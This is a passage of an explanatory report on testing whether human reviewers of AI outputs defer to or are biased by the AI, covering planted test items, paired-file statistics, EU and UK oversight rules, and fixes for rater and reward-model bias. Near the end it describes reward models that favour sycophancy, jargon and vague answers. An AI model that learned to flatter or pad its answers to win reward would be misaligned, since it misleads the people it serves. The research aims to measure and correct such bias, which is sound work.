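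Other guidance supports that reading. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, asks whether a person can really influence a decision and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". In its example, a manager is trained to review every candidate's score but only glances at the candidates marked red before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated. An employer could test for this by planting a strong candidate with a red score. But the guidance doesn't mention mystery shopping, so the toolkit's sentence remains open to interpretation.

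Organisations may overstate how well they check AI outputs. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% said they do so to a significant degree. But when the ICO examined recruitment, it found that employers believed they had meaningful human involvement when they often did not.

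The distinction has legal consequences. Under UK rules that took effect on 5 February 2026, organisations have more freedom to make significant decisions by machine alone, but must provide safeguards when they do (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Those safeguards also apply if a reviewer only rubber-stamps the AI's output. ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance about the new rules from 31 March to 29 May. The guidance does not appear to be final, since ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report dated 13 November, still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is also due.

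The EDPS recommends regular external audits of how far people depend on automated decisions, though it offers this as practical advice rather than legal interpretation. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. It is impossible to tell from that figure alone whether the officers deferred too much, because officers with perfect judgement would follow the system just as often if it were right 95% of the time. Planted items could help answer the question, because the tester knows which recommendations are wrong.

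Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the Act's term for deference. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as these, so companies need to check which timetable applies to their system.

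Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the duty will be hard to enforce. One bad decision rarely proves deference, because a reviewer can approve a wrong recommendation for many reasons. Repeating the process as an experiment after something goes wrong would be slow and expensive. Above all, a court would often need to know what the unbiased decision should have been, and there may be no agreed answer.

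Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of an AI that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which fails a common test that requires at least 80%. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a reviewer might reasonably decide that such small numbers don't show unfairness. If that reviewer approves the AI's list, nobody can be certain whether they made a considered judgement or deferred to the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that courts will have to rely mainly on experts, who could examine records such as how quickly a reviewer made each decision.

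Hidden tests address part of this argument. The tester already knows the right answer for a planted item, and a covert pair doesn't need one. Both can also produce the repeated observations that a single disputed case lacks. But they show how a reviewer tends to behave, which is only indirect evidence of why they approved a particular file. Planted items also work best for clear faults, while the hardest legal disputes are likely to be about fairness.

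Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways regulators could check human oversight. One is a checklist, with items such as whether someone has told the reviewer about automation bias. A checklist is cheap, but a company could pass it even if its reviewers missed every fault. The other is to test whether reviewers catch faulty outputs, but these tests need expert staff and may have to be repeated whenever the system or the team changes. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running tests where a checklist leaves doubt.

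### Is it fair to test people in secret?

Hidden tests deceive the people who take them. Correspondence studies deceive employers who never agreed to take part, and researchers justify this by the public value of the results. An organisation has less justification for deceiving its own reviewers, because it can ask for their agreement beforehand. It can tell them that some of their cases will be tests, explain what happens to the results, and withhold only which cases are tests and which cues they vary. A general warning may make reviewers a little more careful, so the tests may slightly underestimate their usual faults, but that seems acceptable if it avoids lying to them.

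Staff may also see the tests as surveillance, and a manager could misuse them. A reviewer who fears being caught out may start rejecting sound outputs, which would raise the number of faults caught but make the work worse. The organisation can help reduce these risks by collecting only the decision, the reasons and the time, most of which it already logs. The tests don't need webcams or keystroke records. The organisation can also agree with staff representatives to report results for the whole team first.

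An organisation can't promise never to look at individual reviewers, though. The ICO expects organisations to be able to deal with a rogue reviewer, which requires identifying them. The organisation can still promise that it won't discipline anyone over a few test items, and that a reviewer with poor results will have a chance to explain them and take further tests.

The employer may be the reason a reviewer misses a planted fault. EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted jobseekers into categories. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. If an adviser there had missed a planted fault in a test, they might have been doing what their manager wanted. EDPS warns against making the person at the end of the process a scapegoat, and suggests asking why the procedures didn't support them. A tester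 can look for the employer's influence by comparing results across offices, shifts and caseloads before comparing people.

A more practical complaint is that the tests add work. If a reviewer handles 40 files a day and the tester adds two, the workload rises by 5%. On a team that is already rushing, those two files could cause mistakes on real ones. The tests should therefore count towards the reviewer's daily total, so that the reviewer handles two fewer real files and the employer pays for the extra staff time. When reviewers handle disturbing material, the tester should invent no more of it than the test requires.

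Reviewers may learn to spot the tests, as some of Houston's analysts did. If they take special care with the cases they recognise, the results will look too good. The organisation can give reviewers a button to report a suspected test and see whether they do better on the cases they report. It can also retire files after a few uses, because reviewers may tell each other about them.

Reviewers will sometimes press the button on a real case. A reviewer who thinks an application is fake might reject it carelessly, and a real applicant would lose the loan. Reviewers should have to decide every case before they can report it as a test, and the software should respond the same way whether or not the case is real. If they report many real cases as tests, the programme is distracting them and the tester should scale it back.

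## How many test pairs does it take to judge one reviewer?

Judging one reviewer can take hundreds of pairs, even when that reviewer has a substantial bias. Hidden tests can therefore show that a team is biased long before they show which members are responsible.

Suppose a bank gives each of its 500 loan reviewers 100 pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's name. In one pair in ten, the reviewer approves one file and rejects the other. Of these 5,000 pairs, reviewers approve the applicant with the white-sounding name in 2,800 and the one with the Black-sounding name in 2,200. The gap in approval rates is only 1.2 percentage points, but McNemar's test gives a statistic of 72, which chance would almost never produce.

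A team average of 1.2 points could mean that all 500 reviewers have a 1.2-point bias. It could also mean that 400 have no bias and the other 100 favour white names in 80% of their split pairs, which gives each of them a 6-point gap. If the bank retrained or disciplined everyone because of that average, it could be wrong about four reviewers in five.

### Testing one reviewer

For one of the 100 biased reviewers, 10 of the 100 pairs split. If the name made no difference, nine or more of those 10 would favour the same group about 2.1% of the time, and eight or more would do so about 10.9% of the time. A two-sided test at the usual 5% level therefore needs at least nine of the 10 to favour the same group.

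A reviewer who favours white names 80% of the time will reach nine or ten with probability

10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰ = 0.27 + 0.11 = 0.38

The test has a power of 38%, so it will usually miss this reviewer. To raise the power to 80%, the tester needs more split pairs:

| Share of split pairs favouring white names | Gap in approval rates | Split pairs needed | Total pairs, if one in ten splits |
|---|---|---|---|
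| 80% | 6 points | 20 | 200 |
| 65% | 3 points | about 90 | about 900 |

At two hidden test files a day, 200 pairs would take 200 working days, and 900 pairs would take more than three years. Borderline files shorten the test because the reviewer more often decides the two files in a pair differently. They don't shorten it if the extra differences come only from the reviewer's inconsistency.

Passing a short test doesn't show that a reviewer is fair. The tester should report the range of gaps consistent with the results, as well as whether the reviewer passed.

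### How many unbiased reviewers would fail?

The 5% test wrongly flags about 2.1% of unbiased reviewers who have ten split pairs, or about 11 out of 500.

Whether most flagged reviewers are biased depends on how common bias is. If 100 of the 500 are biased as described above, the test flags about 38 of them and 9 of the other 400. If only 25 are biased, it flags about 9 of them and 10 of the other 475. In that case, more than half of the flagged reviewers are unbiased, even though the test and its 5% level have not changed.

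Repeating the test makes false accusations more common. An unbiased reviewer who takes it four times a year has about an 8% chance of failing at least once. If the bank tests five cues each time, such as race, sex and age, the chance rises to about 35%. These figures assume ten split pairs per test and independent results. A manager who remembers only the failures will eventually have apparent evidence of bias against much of the team, even if no one is biased.

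### Treating each employer as a small experiment

*Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019) addresses the same problem with employers. A correspondence study usually sends each employer only a few applications, too few to judge that employer from its own results. Kline and Walters treated each job as a small experiment and used all the experiments together to estimate how much discrimination varies between jobs. They could then combine that estimate with each employer's own record, an approach called empirical Bayes.

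Kline and Walters (2020), in the working paper of *Reasonable Doubt*, found that discrimination was very uneven. The average callback gap between white and Black names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study was about 3 points, but Kline and Walters estimated that its standard deviation across jobs was 8 points. They could separate this variation from chance because each employer had received two applications from each group. Using their preferred model on data from a later study of American graduates by Nunley and colleagues, they estimated that only 17% of jobs discriminated. At those jobs, the odds of a callback were more than 50 times higher for white names.

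To see how the group's results help to judge one employer, take an employer in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study who called back two of the four applicants, both white:

1. If race made no difference, the two callbacks could have gone to any two of the four applicants. There are six possible pairs, so the chance of calling only the two white applicants is 1/6.
2. In fact, 34% of the employers who called back two applicants called only the white ones, about twice as many as chance would produce. From this and the other callback patterns, Kline and Walters calculated that at most 56% of the employers who called back two applicants were not discriminating.
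3. Bayes' rule combines these figures. The probability that the employer is innocent is at most

(1/6 × 0.56) / 0.34 ≈ 0.27

An ordinary test would give this employer a p-value of 1/6, which is very weak evidence. Combined with the group's results, the same data imply at least a 72% chance that the employer discriminates. That justifies a closer look, but accusing employers on this evidence could still be wrong in more than one case in four.

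### What ten applications can detect

Kline and Walters then calculated how well a regulator could do by investigating only employers with at least an 80% chance of discriminating. With four applications per job, the regulator would catch almost nobody. With ten, it would detect 7 to 10% of the discriminating jobs and wrongly investigate fewer than 0.2% of the others (*Reasonable Doubt*, published version, 2021).

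Employers would be discriminating in 170 of 1,000 jobs. The regulator would find between 12 and 17 of these, miss more than 150, and wrongly investigate fewer than two others. It would find 17 by sending five strong applications with Black names and five weak ones with white names, because an employer's preference for weaker white applicants is especially suspicious. That design requires an earlier experiment to separate the effect of race from the effect of quality.

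These results come from a model fitted to Nunley's data, and they depend on the regulator already knowing how discrimination is distributed. No one tested them by sending ten applications to each employer and checking which employers discriminated.

The estimate of that distribution can also be unreliable. *Reasonable uncertainty* (Gu, Ignatiadis and Shaikh, 2025) re-examined a study that sent eight applications to each of 802 jobs in Mexico City. Kline and Walters had estimated that an employer who called back one woman and no men had at least a 74% chance of discriminating against men. When Gu and colleagues allowed for sampling error, that minimum fell to 2%. For employers who called back all four women and no men, it fell only from 97% to 88%. An organisation that borrows the method should be especially wary of conclusions about a reviewer that rest on one or two split pairs.

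### Applying the method to reviewers

The simplest way to use the team's results is to move each reviewer's estimated gap towards the team average, which statisticians call shrinkage. The less data there is on a reviewer, the further the estimate moves. The weight on the reviewer's own result is

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where V is the sampling variance of the reviewer's gap and τ² is the variance of the true gaps across the team. To estimate τ², the tester takes the variance of the measured gaps and subtracts the average sampling variance.

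Suppose the team's average gap is 2 points and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 3. Out of 100 pairs, one reviewer has eight split pairs favouring white names and two favouring Black names. That reviewer's measured gap is 6 points, with a standard error of about 3.1. The weight on the measured gap is 9 / (9 + 9.6) = 0.48, so the estimate becomes 2 + 0.48 × (6 − 2) = 3.9 points. If the same pattern held over 400 pairs, the weight would rise to 0.79 and the estimate to 5.2 points.

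*PEBS* provides some evidence that shrinkage works for raters, although it corrects how each person uses a rating scale rather than their response to a cue. Among 1,394 raters in the PRISM dataset, a single formula for everyone predicted new scores with a typical error of 25.5 points out of 100. Fitting each rater separately cut the error to 23.7, and shrinking those fits towards the average cut it to 23.3, so most of the improvement came from fitting raters separately. The method made predictions worse with some other underlying models.

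Raw counts can also put reviewers in the wrong order. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) covers 169 forensic examiners. The examiner with the highest estimated risk of falsely matching a fingermark had not made the most false matches.

Shrinkage towards an average suits a team in which most people are moderately biased. If most are unbiased and a few are heavily biased, as with Kline and Walters' employers, it makes the worst reviewers look too mild. A better question is then how likely it is that a reviewer belongs to the biased minority. The table gives the answer if biased reviewers favour white names in 80% of their split pairs and everyone else favours neither group:

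| Split pairs favouring white names | If 5% of the team is biased | If 20% of the team is biased |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 8% | 30% |
| 8 of 10 | 27% | 63% |
| 9 of 10 | 59% | 87% |
| 10 of 10 | 85% | 96% |

A reviewer could fairly object that the same result, nine out of ten, is interpreted differently depending on who their colleagues are. It makes sense to use the team's record to decide whom to test next, because someone has to be first. It is much harder to justify using that record to punish someone, and the evidence for a sanction should come from that person's own decisions.

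### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. If acting against an unbiased reviewer costs K and leaving a biased one alone costs G, Kline and Walters' rule is to act when the probability of bias exceeds

K / (K + G)

Under their 80% threshold, a wrongful investigation counts as four times as bad as a missed discriminator. The threshold also limits the false discovery rate, the share of investigated employers who are innocent, to 20%. A fixed p-value cutoff doesn't limit that share. They found that in the four-application design, if every employer with a p-value below 0.01 were investigated, most of those investigated would be innocent.

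For a reviewer, extra testing is a minor burden but a sanction can mean losing their job, so the two decisions need different thresholds. If missing a biased reviewer is four times as bad as an unnecessary retest, the bank should retest anyone with more than a 20% chance of being biased. In the table, a reviewer passes that threshold at eight out of ten if 5% of the team is biased, and at seven out of ten if 20% is.

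The bank also has to decide whether a tiny bias counts. The 2019 paper treated all discrimination as equally bad, and a regulator preparing for the worst case lowered the threshold from 80% to 18% to avoid missing many mild offenders. When the 2020 version gave more weight to severe discrimination, the same regulator raised the threshold slightly, to 83%.

Testing in two rounds works better than acting on one. Suppose the bank retests everyone with at least eight of ten split pairs in one direction, and acts only if at least 15 of 20 new split pairs go in the same direction. Among 500 unbiased reviewers, about 55 would take the second test and about one would fail it, whereas 11 would fail the single test. The reviewer who favours white names 80% of the time would fail both rounds about 55% of the time, compared with 38% for the single test. The second round must use only new pairs, because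 the bank chose these reviewers for their extreme first results and some of those results were due to luck.

Even after two failures, the bank should hear the reviewer's explanation before imposing any sanction.

### Fatigue, learning and bad days

All these calculations assume that a reviewer's decisions are independent and follow a stable rule. Suppose an unbiased reviewer has a bad day and rejects everything, and five of that day's files happen to be the versions with Black names. This could result in five split pairs that all favour white names, but they shouldn't count as five separate pieces of evidence because they share one cause.

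Kline and Walters tested these assumptions on employers in two ways:

- They checked whether an applicant's chances depended on the other applications sent to the same job. In Nunley's data, changing the racial mix of the other three made no significant difference.
- They checked the order of callbacks in Mexico City. If decisions are independent, an employer who calls back two of eight applicants is equally likely to call any two. An employer who stopped after finding enough good candidates would instead call mostly early ones. They found no significant departure from independence, and the first four applications did about as well as the last four.

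They suspected that the assumptions would hold less well with many more applications. A reviewer may judge hundreds of test files over a year, so the bank needs its own checks. It can compare a reviewer's gap early and late in a shift to look for fatigue, and in the first and last months to look for learning. It can also check whether judging one file affects the judgment of the next. Spreading the test files over many days limits the effect of one bad day.

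An average can hide a bias that appears only under strain. If a reviewer favours white names by 12 points in the last two hours of an eight-hour shift and not at all before that, the average gap is 3 points. Shorter shifts might help this reviewer more than bias training. To find such a pattern, the organisation has to record breaks and workload, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note are usually missing from preference datasets.

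Drift also limits how long evidence stays useful. If a reviewer improves after training, combining old and new results will make the reviewer look worse than they are now. Keeping only recent results in the bank avoids this, but leaves fewer split pairs to judge from.

### Estimating bias from past decisions

An organisation may already have thousands of a reviewer's past decisions, but reference answers for only a few hundred files, none of which that reviewer has seen. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using machine bias to measure human bias*, propose a way to combine the two. They define bias as a difference in error rates. For example, a reviewer might approve 95% of the men who deserve a loan but only 70% of the women who do. The method has four steps:

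1. Train a separate model to imitate each reviewer's past decisions. Models usually copy the biases in their training data, which is useful here.
2. Adjust each model's cut-offs for men and women, so that the ratio of the model's approvals to the reviewer's is the same for both groups and for every reviewer. This is meant to remove bias that the training process itself added.
3. Run the models on the files that have reference answers, to estimate what each reviewer would have decided.
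4. Compare how often each model approves deserving women and deserving men, and divide the difference by the ratio from step 2.

Dong and colleagues prove that this recovers the reviewer's bias if the model has the right mathematical form for how the reviewer decides. Each reviewer's files and the reference set must also be random draws from the same population. A bank would break that assumption by sending its hardest files to its most experienced analysts. A reviewer might also break it by relying on something missing from the data, such as a phone call to the applicant.

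Reviewers may share a bias, so Dong and colleagues take the reference answers from a panel of experts who have more time, rather than from a majority vote among the reviewers. A second opinion can also share the first reviewer's bias. In an example from *JABER* (2026), a rater prefers a longer but worse answer, and a second judge who also favours length confirms the choice.

Dong's team tested the method on four public datasets about income, credit card default, promotion and hospital readmission. The applicants' and patients' details were real, but the researchers simulated the reference answers and the decisions of ten reviewers. The simulated reviewers correctly approved about 95% of deserving men and between 50% and 90% of deserving women. The researchers gave the imitating models the wrong mathematical form to see whether the method would still work.

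| Method | Average error in the estimated bias |
|---|---|
| New method, 100 reference answers per group | 5 to 13 points |
| New method, 400 reference answers per group | 3 to 9 points |
| Comparing approval rates, with no reference answers | 12 to 25 points |

The ranges cover the different datasets and types of bias. The method also usually beat a model trained directly on the reference answers, though in a few settings the two did about equally well.

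These errors are small enough to detect a 40-point bias in a reviewer, but too large to detect a 6-point bias. Small biases are hard to detect partly because only 20 or 30% of the simulated applicants deserved approval, so 100 reference answers per group include only 20 or 30 women who deserved it. The test also used no real reviewers, whose habits may be harder to imitate.

The method needs no hidden files, so a bank could run it on its existing records to decide which reviewers to test first. The bank would then have to confirm the result with paired tests, because a model that imitates a reviewer can't show whether changing only the name would have changed the decision.

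## What can be done about inconsistent or biased reviewers?

An organisation can change how reviewers work or adjust their judgements afterwards. If developers train a model on those judgements, they can also correct the model. The right remedy depends on which fault the tests have found. For example, statistical weighting can reduce the effect of careless raters, but it doesn't correct a bias that the whole team shares.

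### Hiding names and balancing answers

The most direct remedy for bias is to hide the detail that triggers it. If a bank removes applicants' names from loan files, reviewers can't react to them, and another employee can check applicants' identities. An address or other detail can still reveal an applicant's race, so the bank should check whether colleagues can guess it from the edited files.

Hiding names can also backfire. In a French experiment published in 2015, Luc Behaghel and colleagues found that employers interviewed and hired fewer minority candidates when they received anonymous résumés. These employers had volunteered, so they may have treated minority candidates unusually well when résumés weren't anonymous. An employer who doesn't know a candidate's background also can't make allowances for it. A bank should therefore run paired tests first, and hide names if the tests show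 that its reviewers discriminate.

When raters compare AI answers, developers can randomise which answer appears on the left. Suppose a rater picks the left-hand answer without thinking 20% of the time, and otherwise prefers answer A 70% of the time. If A is always on the left, the rater chooses it 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 76% of the time. With random order, the figure is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 66%. Random order removes A's advantage from being on the left, but the thoughtless choices still pull the result towards 50%.

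Developers can limit length bias by pairing answers of similar length, but the labels then contain little information about how much detail people want.

### Changing the question or training the raters

Clearer criteria help when raters interpret a word like "helpful" differently. One option is to use detailed rubrics, although they barely separated good legal answers from weaker ones in the lawyers' experiment. Another is to change the question raters are asked or teach them a rule for answering it.

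In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested both. Participants compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. Each move subtracted a point, each coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50.

Developers usually assume that people prefer the route with the higher partial return, meaning the one that collects more points. But people may prefer the route with less regret, meaning the one that departs less from the best possible decisions. In the researchers' lottery example, winning has a higher partial return than losing, but buying the ticket is a mistake in terms of regret whatever the result. A developer who assumes the wrong rule will misread the labels.

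The researchers tried to make people's choices fit each rule more closely:

| Change | People per group | Fit to partial return | Fit to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each route's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Closer | Closer |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Closer | Closer |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Closer | No clear change |
| Change the question | 9 | Slightly closer | No significant change |

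The original question was "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return version asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the regret version asked which one reflected "better decision-making". In a game with random events, a question written to encourage a third rule significantly shifted people towards the regret rule instead.

A closer fit didn't always lead to a better reward function either. Labels from people who had learned to calculate partial return produced a worse reward function than the control group's labels did. Teaching people about regret helped when they rated the same game, and changing the question mostly helped too.

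One objection is that these methods shape the preferences they are supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the methods change how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. That is plausible in the game, because the researchers had taught everyone how many points each outcome was worth. But nobody else can observe the goals of a rater comparing chatbot answers, so a developer can't easily tell whether a new question clarified the rater's view or changed it.

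A developer may have good reason to impose a criterion, just as a bank imposes a credit policy, but it shouldn't then describe the resulting labels as what people prefer. As a check, it could train one model on labels from the old questions and another on labels from the new ones, then ask a separate group simply which model's answers they prefer.

The results also matter less for ordinary chatbot ratings, because the rules differ mainly when people judge a sequence of decisions, such as the steps a software agent takes. Most ratings of language models concern a single answer.

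### Judging before seeing the AI's advice

An organisation can reduce deference by having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios. Half the AI recommendations matched an expert panel's preferred answer, and half contained a deliberate teaching error.

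One group answered, saw the recommendation and could then revise. Another saw the recommendation before answering.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after a sound recommendation | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Correct after a misleading recommendation | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Fully copied a misleading recommendation | 25.8% | 46.8% |

Judging first raised accuracy by 16.2 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 1.0 point when the AI was right. On these figures, it would raise overall accuracy if the AI were wrong more than about 6% of the time. Yan's adjusted estimate implies a larger loss of 4 or 5 points, which would move the break-even point to about 20%, but chance could also explain the whole loss. These trainees received bad advice half the time, and people who rarely receive it may behave differently.

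Wrong advice can influence people even after it is no longer on the screen. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged whether defendants were guilty. Those who had not yet seen the AI's incorrect assessment were more accurate than those who had seen it in the previous step. This comparison doesn't show that judging first improves the final decision, because the more accurate group had not yet seen the AI's assessment.

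Other studies had less encouraging results for asking reviewers to judge before they see the AI's answer. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded provisional answers first took no longer, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers. The AI was more accurate than they were, so ignoring it was a disadvantage. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence that judging first made people less likely to accept incorrect recommendations.

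Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found a way in which it can do harm. In their last experiment, 86 people decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, they saw the AI's answer with the photographs. In another, they decided alone and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. Overall accuracy was about the same, but judging first led to more mistakes on the pairs the AI got wrong:

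- When participants saw the AI's answer immediately, they agreed with it on about 28% of these pairs.
- When they judged first, they made the AI's mistake unaided on about 26%. The software never asked them to look again, because they and the AI agreed.
- On another 12%, they judged correctly, saw that the AI disagreed and switched to its wrong answer. That brought the total to 38%.

Participants made almost as many of these mistakes without seeing the AI's answer as they did with it, so few of the mistakes came from deferring to the AI. An organisation that shows reviewers the AI's advice only after the two disagree should have a second person check a random sample of cases where they agree.

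Some reviewers rely on AI too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Asking such people to commit to a view before they see the AI's prediction could make the problem worse. A team can use planted items to find out whether its reviewers rely on AI too much or too little before it changes the procedure.

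Recording a first view also lets researchers count how often people abandon their own answer for the AI's, as *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) points out. With planted items, an organisation can count helpful and harmful changes separately. Among Yan's trainees who judged first, 19.5% of answers changed from wrong to right after sound advice, and 10.3% changed from right to wrong after misleading advice.

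### Making it easier to correct the AI

Reviewers may also accept a bad recommendation because rejecting it takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction required extra effort. If a bank asks for a written reason only when a reviewer overrides the AI, busy reviewers have an incentive to agree. The bank could ask for a short reason whether they agree or override.

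Reviewers also need to know when to disagree with the AI. In the loan experiment reported by ASU News, frequent disagreement made decisions worse, and overrides helped mainly when the AI's signals seemed to contradict each other or the case. Training reviewers to look for such contradictions is therefore more promising than telling them to distrust the AI. Support for giving them an implicit association test is weaker, because the test did not clearly make people less likely to follow biased advice.

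### Estimating which raters are reliable

After collecting the labels, a developer can give more weight to reliable raters instead of removing inconsistent ones. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating each rater's accuracy without reference answers.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each compare the same 100 pairs of answers. All three agree on 34 pairs. Ana is outvoted on 18, Ben on 24 and Cara on 24. For simplicity, assume that either answer in a pair is equally likely to be better, and that each rater's accuracy is the same whichever answer is better.

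1. Start by treating the majority choice as correct.
2. Score each rater against it. Ana matches the majority on 82% of pairs, and Ben and Cara each match it on 76%.
3. Use these scores to reconsider each pair. When Ana disagrees with the other two, the odds that she is right are (0.82 / 0.18) / (0.76 / 0.24)² = 0.45, which is a probability of 31%.
4. Score the raters again, this time counting each answer as correct in proportion to its probability.
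5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

The estimates settle at 90% for Ana and 60% for Ben and Cara. The odds that Ana is right when she is outvoted are now (0.9 / 0.1) / (0.6 / 0.4)² = 4, a probability of 80%. The final labels therefore follow Ana rather than the majority on those 18 pairs.

Ana agrees with each colleague on 58 pairs, while Ben and Cara agree with each other on only 52, little more than they would by chance. If the three reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, the best explanation is that Ana is usually right and the other two are often guessing.

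The full method estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, a table of how likely the rater is to give each label for each possible true answer. The method can therefore distinguish a rater who calls too many pairs a tie from one who often picks the wrong answer.

### Using reliability to train a language model

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, built this method into language model training. Their version, reliability-guided preference optimisation, first estimates the most likely label for each pair and discards probable ties. It then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. With a scaling constant of 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two split among equally reliable raters has 0.51. Standard training would weight both equally.

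The researchers used two datasets: MultiPref, with 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, and part of HelpSteer2, with 11,824 comparisons. They added their method to three existing training methods on two open models, then tested the resulting models on benchmarks where an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model.

Of the 36 scores, 32 improved, 15 of them significantly. The other four fell by at most 1.1 points. For example, with direct preference optimisation on MultiPref, one model's win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3% on a benchmark that adjusts for length, and from 43.7% to 46.6% on a set of harder questions.

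Some of the largest gains from reliability weights came where ordinary training had failed. On HelpSteer2, one training method cut a model's win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. Adding the weights raised it only to 25.6%, still below where it started, so on that measure the developer would have done better not to train on those labels.

HelpSteer2 also doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the record in place of a rater's identity, so the reliability scores for that dataset may not describe individual people. In MultiPref, where the raters are known, the share of pairs classed as ties rose from 12% to 29%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from discarding doubtful pairs. A simpler filter, which removed pairs on which raters had reported low confidence, raised the length-adjusted win rate to only 36.1%, but another simple filter might do better.

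### When weighting rewards the wrong people

The method depends on raters making unrelated mistakes. Suppose instead that Ana always picks the better answer, while Ben and Cara always pick the longer one, which is better only half the time. Ben and Cara always form the majority, so step 2 scores them at 100% and Ana at 50%. Her score is no better than chance, so her labels get no weight. Repeating the steps changes nothing, because Ben and Cara's shared bias still counts as evidence that both are accurate.

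If Ana also always picked the longer answer, all three would score 100%, and the fault would stay hidden.

The same thing can happen to a minority with different values or experience. In a pool with few Black raters, most raters might label the conversation about a lynching tree "safe". If similar disagreements were common, Black raters would look unreliable and their labels would count for less. Huang and colleagues say their estimated "true preference" isn't meant to impose one correct answer, but training still uses a single preferred answer for each pair.

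Planted items can help with the shared mistake. If the developer includes ten pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better, Ana will get all ten right and the other two will get none. The developer should also check which groups of reviewers have their labels count for less, and have people review a sample of the overruled labels before training on the rest.

### Testing the reward model with pairs

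A reward model can rely on a cue more heavily than people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they used 100 questions and made two versions of an answer:

1. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, for example by padding it with redundant phrases.
2. It then rewrote the result to remove the feature again. Both versions had now gone through rewriting, so a general preference for rewritten text was less likely to affect the comparison.
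3. Four reward models scored both versions, and three people chose between them.

Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. On average, the models tended to favour these features (a correlation of +0.36 between a feature's presence and their choices), while people slightly disliked them (−0.12). People and reward models agreed fairly well about lists, but disagreed more than half the time about jargon and vagueness.

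The researchers then examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, raters preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A model can learn such a pattern as a shortcut even if raters had other reasons for their choices. For instance, an answer with more technical terms may also have been more accurate.

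### Repairing the model with counterfactual pairs

To remove the shortcut, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and added the feature to the rejected answer. They trained the model to still prefer the other answer. If the feature was jargon, this gave the training data more examples in which the answer with jargon lost.

After the extra training, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test of reward models stayed about the same. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before this training, the models had not favoured lists or sycophancy more than people did, so the training pushed them too far against both. Developers should therefore measure whether a model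 has a bias before trying to correct it.

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) reduced the risk of teaching a model that shorter is better. They made versions of an answer with a different length but the same meaning, and others with worse content but the same length. If changing the length reversed the reward model's choice in more than half of the comparisons for a pair of answers, they treated the original preference as biased and reversed the training label. They also trained the model to prefer the original answer to the worse one of equal length.

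This reduced length bias and made answers more concise. But the new labels come partly from the reward model's own choices between answers of equal length, so a developer should have people check a sample of them.

### Reward models that react to identity

Developers can run the same kind of test with identity cues. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added phrases such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of otherwise identical answers. An unbiased reward model should prefer each version half the time.

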